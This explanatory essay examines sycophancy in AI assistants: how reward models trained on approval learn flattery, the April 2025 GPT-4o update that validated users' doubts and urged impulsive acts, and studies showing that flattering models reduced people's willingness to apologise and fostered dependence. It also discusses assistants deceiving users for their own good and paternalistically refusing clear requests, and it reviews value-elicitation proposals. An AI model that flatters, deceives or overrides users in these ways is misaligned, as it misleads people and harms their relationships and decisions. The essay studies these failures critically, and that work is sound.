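A language model first learns to continue text, which does not make it a good assistant. To improve it, a company has the model write two answers to the same question and asks a person to pick the better one. Engineers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score, *r*. The usual formula for the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is

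chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If 73% of people prefer the answer that takes the woman's side, the formula scores that answer one point higher than the other. The company then has the language model write more answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users can supply another score. The language model picks up flattery from these scores without anyone asking for it, much as the simulated recommender in Gorman and Armstrong's study picked up cliffhangers.

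Edelman and colleagues group this kind of training with other methods based on revealed preference, because a comparison records which answer someone picked but not whether they picked it because it was correct, well written or flattering. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed a large set of such comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

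Kazeev and Phan add that people welcome correction least when it threatens their identity or status. Non-expert raters also tend to judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length, so training can reward a legal answer that only sounds right. Both problems are worse because the woman rates the answer within seconds, long before she finds out whether her sister is still speaking to her.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

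On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

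A made-up numerical example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant.

| | Main reward signal | Thumbs-up signal | Total with 10% weight on thumbs-up | Total with 40% weight on thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the thumbs-up signal has more than about 29% of the weight. Training then makes such answers more common, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the main signal.

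OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the company had just used in training.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over their impression and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the release was a mistake. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

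In its first post on the episode, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

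### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. On requests for everyday advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

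The Reddit figure may overstate sycophancy. The researchers picked only posts where readers blamed the writer, so every disagreement between a model and the readers counted as sycophancy, including any that came from poor judgement. A model that decided blame by coin flip would have sided with half of the writers. The comparison on everyday advice does not have this weakness, and it also found that models were more approving than people.

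Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who talked to the endorsing, or sycophantic, model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger. In messages to the other person, 50% of those who had received a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

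Even so, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair". A warmer tone did not change the effect on their judgement. Neither did telling them whether the reply came from a person or an AI, so labelling advice as AI-written would probably not protect anyone.

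The researchers did not include a neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who was wronged should not necessarily apologise. The researchers measured intentions after a single session, so we do not know how many relationships suffered.

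Higher ratings also don't show that participants acted against their values, since nobody asked them to reconsider. Researchers could tell participants afterwards that the model takes everyone's side, then ask which version they would want for their next quarrel. Those who switched to the critical version would have been missing information, like the used-car buyer, while those who kept the flattering one might have wanted comfort.

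### Liking a companion and wanting one

A single conversation can't show whether people go on enjoying a flattering or affectionate model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, by adjusting its internal activity, and gave each participant one version at random. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a continuing relationship, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

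Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately because the two can differ, as when a gambler keeps playing a game he no longer enjoys. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference for the warm versions | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Stable |
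| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the start and end only |

Participants gradually tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more, so a company that tested the versions for one day would have overestimated the appeal of warmth. The growing sadness is less clear evidence of unhealthy wanting, because most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. People are often sad to leave things that are good for them.

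Kirk and colleagues therefore also looked for benefits. After a month, people with warm versions were no better off in emotional health, loneliness or social connection than people with cold ones. People assigned to discuss personal problems had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. The political group seems to have improved while the personal group stayed the same, so personal conversations may have replaced something more useful instead of doing direct harm.

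About 23% of participants wanted the model more over time while liking it less, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. That figure alone is not alarming, because random drift in ratings would put about a quarter of people in each of the four combinations of more or less liking and more or less wanting. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal topics, it was one more for every 11.

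Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour, the average rose by nearly one point a year. The typical 2025 model was approaching the level that had produced the strongest attachment in the trial.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied emotional use of ChatGPT earlier. In a four-week trial with 981 people, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices and to discuss a particular kind of topic. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. A companion study by Jason Phang and colleagues (2025) used software to analyse more than three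 million conversations and found that a small group of users accounted for much of the emotional use. Here too, average effects could hide serious harm to a few people.

### What the companies say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can just write it. But if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should help them learn. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion.

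OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should serve what people value, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of that.

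The Spec also has a rule against a common way of flattering users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask the model to argue for a particular point of view, but the model should not assume they want this just because it guesses they would like to hear it.

The two approaches would often lead to the same answer. Suppose a student asks an assistant every week to write his essay. Anthropic's test depends mainly on whether he would, on reflection, be glad to have relied on the assistant. OpenAI's approach starts from the request and lets the model mention that he may learn less. Under either approach, the assistant would probably write the essay and add a comment, or offer to help him write his own. The answers could differ more if the student has said nothing about his aims, because Anthropic's test then requires a guess about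 him, while OpenAI's approach starts from the request by default.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases. Edelman and colleagues similarly object that, in all such documents, writers have to patch a vague principle after it fails in a new situation.

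### Has sycophancy fallen?

A written aim is weak evidence of how a model behaves. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

The companies report progress on some tests. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its sycophancy score had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5. Its early data from real conversations showed a fall of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier model for sycophancy in simulated conversations. But when the company had these models take over older conversations that had already gone wrong, they changed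 course appropriately in only 10% to 37% of cases, depending on the model.

Anthropic has also examined real requests for personal guidance. Willison quotes a passage from its 2026 study in which the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and describes these as exceptions to a lower general rate. Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery made people less willing to apologise also concerned relationships. The 38% and 25% figures come from a different test than the earlier figures, so they cannot show whether sycophancy has risen or fallen.

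A lower sycophancy score is not always an improvement, because a model can get one by disagreeing with users whether or not they are right. Suppose 100 users each describe a quarrel, and 50 of them are right and 50 are wrong. The old model supports 45 of those who are right and 25 of those who are wrong, while the new one supports 20 and 5. A test that uses only the users who are wrong would show sycophancy falling from 50% to 10%. But the old model judged 70 of the 100 cases correctly (45 users who were right and 25 who were wrong), and the new one only 65 (20 and 45). A good test needs both kinds of user, and outsiders need to repeat it on each new model for the results to show a trend.

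Companies could also ask users to rate advice later, perhaps after a week, when they know more about its consequences. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that later ratings would favour less ingratiating models. But a man who cut off his brother on a chatbot's advice may still be pleased a week later, because he has not heard his brother's side. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests of sycophancy before release, because they doubt that companies will give up a trait that brings users back.

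### Overriding people for their own good

One response is to train an assistant on results, such as whether a patient recovers or a business survives, instead of on approval. Kazeev and Phan warn that such an assistant could learn to deceive people for their own good. If patients take their medicine more reliably when they overestimate its benefits, the assistant would score higher by exaggerating them. Kazeev and Phan call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because one uses deception to win approval and the other uses it to improve outcomes. They would forbid both by requiring the assistant to be honest, however good the expected result of deceiving someone.

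An honest assistant can still be paternalistic if it refuses a clear request because it predicts the person will regret it. The October 2026 Spec warns about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

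This restraint has a practical reason as well as a moral one. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to send an angry email, and 100 of them would regret it. The assistant flags 80 of those 100, but also 180 of the other 900. If it refuses to send the flagged emails, it saves 80 people from regret and blocks 180 who would not have regretted it. If it instead asks "Do you still want to send this?", the 180 lose a few seconds and the 80 get a chance to reconsider. Refusing would make more sense if the harm were severe and irreversible, or if the email threatened someone else.

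Asking is also better when a request is vague. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user who asks about health and an assistant that establishes that she cares about "vitality and joy", not about living as long as possible. That could save her from a joyless diet plan. But if the assistant assumed this without asking, a user who wanted to live to 100 would get the wrong advice and might never find out why.

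People can also authorise an assistant to refuse some of their later requests. A man might tell his assistant on Sunday not to send messages to his former wife after midnight, then ask it to send one at 1 a.m. on Friday. If the assistant refuses, it is following his earlier instruction, which works like the screen-time limits people set for themselves. But he may have a good reason to write that night, such as their child being ill. When he sets the rule, the assistant could ask how he wants to be able to lift it, for example by waiting ten minutes or confirming that it is an emergency.

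## Can values be measured well enough to guide a system?

An assistant can ask one person whether he still wants to send an angry email. A company that ranks posts or trains a model for millions of people would first have to decide what counts as a value, then record those people's values in a form that a program can use. Edelman and his colleagues have developed a detailed proposal and tested part of it with 500 people.

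### Values as habits of attention

Edelman starts with what happens before a choice. Someone who makes a joke at work chose it over saying nothing, but the joke occurred to him because he was already in the habit of looking for things to joke about. Edelman calls such a habit an attentional policy. Two shoppers with different attentional policies may have identical receipts if one buys a kettle because she always looks for the lowest price and the other buys the same kettle because she always looks for something that will last.

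Edelman counts only some of these habits as values. A driver watches the road to avoid a crash and would happily let a machine do it. A woman who is open with her friends may benefit when they help her with a problem, but she also thinks openness is part of what makes a friendship good. Edelman calls her policy constitutive because she regards it as part of living well rather than a means to something else.

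To check that she really has this policy, an interviewer would ask for recent examples. She should remember moments when she could have been open, including some she let pass. She should also know when openness is out of place, such as when giving directions to a stranger. Further questions would separate values from mere means.

| Question | Driver watching the road | Woman who is open with friends |
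|---|---|---|
| Why is this wise? | One clear reason: to avoid a crash | Many loosely connected reasons, and a sense that there are more |
| What if you could get the benefits without it? | Would gladly stop | Would carry on |
| Would you let a clone or a machine do it for you? | Yes | No |
| Do you keep checking whether it is working? | Yes | No, her attention is on the conversation |

Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree, but he gives no figures. His definition also leaves out much of what people usually call values, including political causes and ideas about how a family or a nation should be.

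### Which choices would count

Janet took a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com to feed her children. Edelman would ask her these questions to check that taking responsibility for her family is one of her values. If it is, and it also guided her search for work, he would call her decision a "meaningful choice", his term for a choice that expresses a person's values. If she looked only for jobs that paid, her decision would not count as one.

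Oddly, this means Edelman treats Janet's desperate search for a way to feed her children as a means to an end, even though feeding them is presumably as important to her as anything in her life.

He proposes that economists, recommender systems and voting systems count only meaningful choices. Suppose 100 people take jobs at Soulcrushingjobs.com and 60 take jobs at a care home. Interviews suggest that 10 of the 100 and 40 of the 60 were guided by their values. Soulcrushingjobs.com ranks higher on revealed preference, but the care home ranks higher on meaningful choices. A company could then no longer look good merely because people had no alternative.

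However, this method ignores 110 of the 160 workers, who probably have the fewest options. They may know better than anyone which employer pays enough to live on. Edelman suggests asking such people whether they wish their situation had been different, though he is not sure how to include their answers in the calculation.

He also admitted his data are harder to collect than purchase records. People have to be more introspective and articulate, and their answers are much harder to verify. He did not propose using the interviews on a large scale, but hoped researchers could eventually automate them.

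### From interviews to a moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an automated version called Moral Graph Elicitation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent who wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework, and the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

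Some people began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The interviewer then asked about a time when they had acted on what mattered to them, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. It summarised their answers on a "values card" that they could edit, with a title and a short list of things to attend to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

The cards can distinguish values that share a name. For one person, honesty means admitting how weak the evidence for a claim is. For another, it means noticing how a listener could misunderstand, and for a third, it means saying what she feels even when that is hard.

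The researchers then looked at how the values fit together. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had replaced one value with another. In one story, someone who used to offer people a list of different viewpoints now helped them put their own thoughts into words. Participants read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most people said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. By "wiser" they meant that the new value captures what was important about the old one, or balances it with something else that matters.

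They ranked the values with PageRank, a method that Google developed for web pages. Suppose most people think that helping the girl put her thoughts into words is wiser than listing viewpoints, and also wiser than just giving her facts. Most also think that helping her find someone with experience is wiser still. In a simplified version of the method, each value starts with one point and passes its total along its arrow:

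| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| List viewpoints | 0 | 1 |
| Give facts | 0 | 1 |
| Help her put her thoughts into words | 2 | 3 |
| Help her find someone with experience | 1 | 4 |

Helping her express her thoughts would rank first in a simple count of arrows. PageRank ranks finding someone with experience first, because that value improves on one that had already improved on two others. PageRank lets a good idea from a few people rise to the top, but it also gives some votes great influence. If the arrow between the top two values pointed the other way, finding someone with experience would drop to one point.

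### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and politics. Participants typically took 15 minutes and together produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. The arrows were consistent except for one small circle in which values ranked above one another. In about 4% of cases the researchers could not resolve a conflict between two values and left the comparison out.

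About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come top. People who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as the others. On the abortion question, some values from women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

These are good signs that people will accept the process, but weaker evidence that it measures their values. People readily accept flattering descriptions of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality profile and told each one it was based on their own test. On average they rated its accuracy above four out of five. A card that describes someone as caring about honesty or wisdom might get a similar response. Researchers could check whether the process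 measures values by also showing participants another person's card, and by having a different model interview them a month later.

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply to new situations. Participants judged which values would be wise to use for the question they had picked. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but cards vague enough to suit any question would get the same result.

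The researchers left training a model on the graph for future work, so the trial cannot show whether a model that followed these values would serve people better than one trained on approval.

### Objections to rankings and written principles

Edelman and colleagues (2025) argue that a system needs to record more than people's preferences. Their thick models of value also represent what kind of thing a value is, and how it relates to a person's reasons and to other values.

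A ranking of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. Someone who puts her career before her family ranks the two in the same order whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. Two communities may disagree about moderating online speech because one cares about finding the truth and the other about people's safety. If a system records only that they rank the policies in opposite orders, nobody can use the record to look for a policy that serves both aims. Bernheim and Rangel discard distorted choices, but that does not supply the missing reasons.

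Written principles have a different weakness, which is that one principle can justify conflicting actions. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant instructed to be helpful could supply them so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Each response fits the instruction. This is a bigger problem for a short list of principles than for a document such as Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which explains its reasons at length.

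Values cards only partly avoid the problem, because they are also text. Klingefjord and colleagues write that the policies on them are "never nebulous, ambiguous, or vapid". Yet one card about honesty lists moments "when words resonate in my body" as something to attend to. It is unclear what that would mean for a language model answering a question about homework.

Edelman and colleagues suggest several criteria for what counts as a value or norm. A candidate might have to fit a certain format, come from a real social practice, prove useful from many points of view, or improve on an earlier value. They concede that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. The moral graph is the example they describe in most detail, and much of the practical case for thick models therefore depends on the trial with 500 people.

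### Paying companies for results

Edelman and Klingefjord also want to use people's values to change what companies earn money from. Their *Market Intermediaries*, a June 2025 post for the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group that Edelman co-founded, describes an AI agent that would negotiate with a service provider for many customers at once. The agent would ask the customers what they hope to gain from the service and pay the provider according to how much the customers benefited. Similar contracts already exist where results are easy to measure. For example, airlines can pay for maintenance according to whether their aircraft can fly on schedule.

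Suppose 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for an AI assistant. The company earns $200,000 whether or not the assistant helps them. An intermediary offers to pay the company $15 for each customer who is no better off and $30 for each who is better off instead. If the assistant helps 30% of them, the company earns $195,000. If it helps 60%, the company earns $240,000. The company then has a reason to improve the assistant in ways that customers value.

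The company has the same reason to make customers tell the intermediary that they are better off. The post acknowledges that companies might try this, for instance by bribing customers to leave false reviews. A reader of the post raised another difficulty: results can depend on things a company does not control, such as whether a gym's members turn up.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test the idea on 200 people in the summer of 2025. Its AI would find out what was missing from their social lives, match them with outings and events, and pay the organisers. In an earlier funding proposal, the institute gave the AI $20,000 to spend and said it would compare the results with participants' ordinary spending. That is $100 each, and people may well enjoy $100 of free outings however an AI chooses them. A fairer comparison would give another group $100 to spend as they liked.

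In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for people to test a social app for this research. It does not appear to have published results since. According to the proposal, even a success might not carry over to a larger market, because a group of 200 would probably not include people trying to cheat the system.

### Is there a true self to find?

All these methods assume that a person has values that a good interview can bring out. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden deny that each of us has an inner rational self with settled preferences. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches describes their version of a well-known example, in which Joe is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. He cares about his health,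 but he also values small pleasures and spontaneity.

A man sees cake in the cafeteria and decides that today is for pleasure. At home, he sees his waist in the mirror and regrets eating it. Like the office worker who preferred the burger at the counter, he may have made no mistake in the cafeteria. He weighed the same considerations differently in the cafeteria and at home because he was paying attention to different things.

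This is a particular problem for Edelman, who defines values by what people attend to. An interview directs a person's attention, much as the mirror does. If Joe talks about his health for 15 minutes, his card may record that he looks for food that will keep him well. If he talks about his grandmother's baking instead, he might end up with a different card, and he could be sincere in both conversations.

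The critics accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same product and a customer picks the more expensive one, we can reasonably assume she would rather have paid less. Sugden would give up preferences as a standard and judge an economy by whether it gives people more options. But in a collective trap, an extra option can leave everyone worse off, and many of the American students who used TikTok seemed to believe this was true of the app.

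DesRoches replies that Joe needs only an ordinary ability to think about his choices, both in the cafeteria and away from it. Joe may have a value commitment to his health, meaning that he cares about it on reflection and treats that concern as fairly settled. This commitment gives him a reason to plan how he eats over time, and his choices express his values if they fit the plan.

The plan can leave room for occasional cake. Joe can also abandon it if he reconsiders, or depart from it when a temptation is unusually strong. DesRoches borrows a test for such exceptions from the philosopher David Gauthier. Joe should ask whether he would be content to give in every time he wanted cake this much. He can have a slice if he wants it this much only at weddings, but should stick to the fruit if he feels that way every Tuesday.

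DesRoches also argues that Joe should keep to his plan without first drinking a litre of water to blunt his appetite, since he would get the same healthy lunch without the discomfort. That is good advice for people who can follow it, but the participants who paid to keep limits on their phones evidently doubted that they could.

This reply shows that someone can have stable values even if his individual choices vary, but it doesn't show how to discover those values. DesRoches assumes that Joe has the commitment and leaves measuring it to economists. He also accepts that a cafeteria owner who knew about the commitment still couldn't tell whether today's cake was part of the plan. His argument therefore gives a company more reason to let people set their own plans than to steer each choice for them.

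### Bias in the interview

GPT-4, the interviewer, may supply some of the values it reports. Edelman and colleagues criticise systems that suggest an idea to a user and then treat her acceptance as proof that she already held it. GPT-4 did something similar when it drafted each card and asked the participant to approve it. The stories about becoming wiser have the same problem, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method is susceptible to the model's biases. They could test for this by showing half the participants a story in which the change goes the other way. If most people still saw an improvement, that would suggest the story influenced their votes more than the values did.

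The interview may also remove disagreements that people care about. According to Edelman and colleagues, participants who first wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, citing the Bible, later focused on things like helping her talk to trusted mentors. That may be what they valued all along. But a person can want the girl to have a mentor and still believe that abortion is wrong for everyone. The cards leave out this belief because it concerns how other people should live, and such omissions partly explain the low number of unresolved conflicts.

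People who are used to talking about their feelings may find it easier to produce a card that others admire. A care worker might treat patients very wisely but struggle to describe what she pays attention to. If eloquent people's cards do better, the graph could favour educated people while appearing to represent everyone. The trial matched Americans on age, sex and politics, but the researchers do not list education or income among the matched characteristics. They could test for this bias by comparing how often values from people with different levels of education rank highest.

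### Who controls the questions?

The people who run such a system have considerable power over its results. In the trial, the researchers chose the three questions, wrote the interviewer's instructions and decided how to merge similar cards. But they published the moral graph, and outsiders can trace each winning value back to what participants said. This makes the creators' influence easier to challenge than it would be with a company's reward model, which gives a score without a reason.

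In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman discusses whether his format has hidden values built into it. He would test this by checking that the format can express values and norms people already recognise, and that it cannot express things that are plainly neither. The test is sensible, but someone has to pick the examples, and a format can pass while leaving out political commitments that many people regard as their deepest values.

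In the same interview, he says his group often thinks about the danger of concentrated power, and he does not claim to have prevented it. An intermediary that spent money for tens of thousands of people could determine whether a company survived. The institute suggests having several audited, non-profit intermediaries compete for customers. People could then leave a bad one, but the most successful intermediary would still be the one most people signed up for, which is a revealed preference.

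### Fixed standards instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan want to rely less on people's preferences, even those they hold after reflection. They think an AI system should aim for competence, which they define by results, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that each standard can be checked against something other than public opinion. Researchers can compare a model's factual claims with reality, its advice with the outcome, and the confidence it expresses with the probabilities it has calculated.

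Suppose a man asks whether his friend's restaurant will survive its first three years, and the model estimates a 30% chance. Researchers could score its forecast by the squared difference from the outcome, counting survival as 1 and failure as 0, so a lower score is better. If the model gives him its 30% estimate, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If it instead gives him a flattering 80%, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. The honest forecast has the better expected score because the scoring depends on whether the restaurant survives, not on how much he likes the answer.

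He cannot decide from the score alone whether to invest, since he may care more about helping his friend than about keeping his savings. Kazeev and Phan accept that competence depends on a goal, and in their scheme "the metric is fixed by the user's goal". Their example is education, where a recommendation might improve a student's earnings, her independence or social cohesion. The choice among these depends on values, and Kazeev and Phan would let AI systems adapt to people's different answers, so a system still has to find out what people value.

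The standards also rule out less than they seem to. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They do not want AI to endorse physical punishment, but it is legal in the home in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a model could describe it accurately and honestly. If a parent wants a healthy child, the standard of competence counts against physical punishment, because there is evidence that it causes harm. If the parent wants only immediate obedience, the model needs a further reason to put the child's welfare first.

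Even an assistant's standard of honesty depends partly on what users will accept. Kazeev and Phan expect people to abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch, so they would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They would make the standard stricter as society allows.

Kazeev and Phan defend the standards partly as what people want when they reflect on the AI they would like to have. These reflective preferences are hard to measure, for the same reasons that apply to Edelman's interviews. Their other defence is that accurate information, honesty and predictable rules help with almost any goal. This does not depend on what anyone prefers, but it applies to bad goals too. An assistant could competently help a company make a legal video app harder to put down without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits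 for help that is lawful but harmful, and someone would have to decide whether an hour of unwanted scrolling counts as harm.
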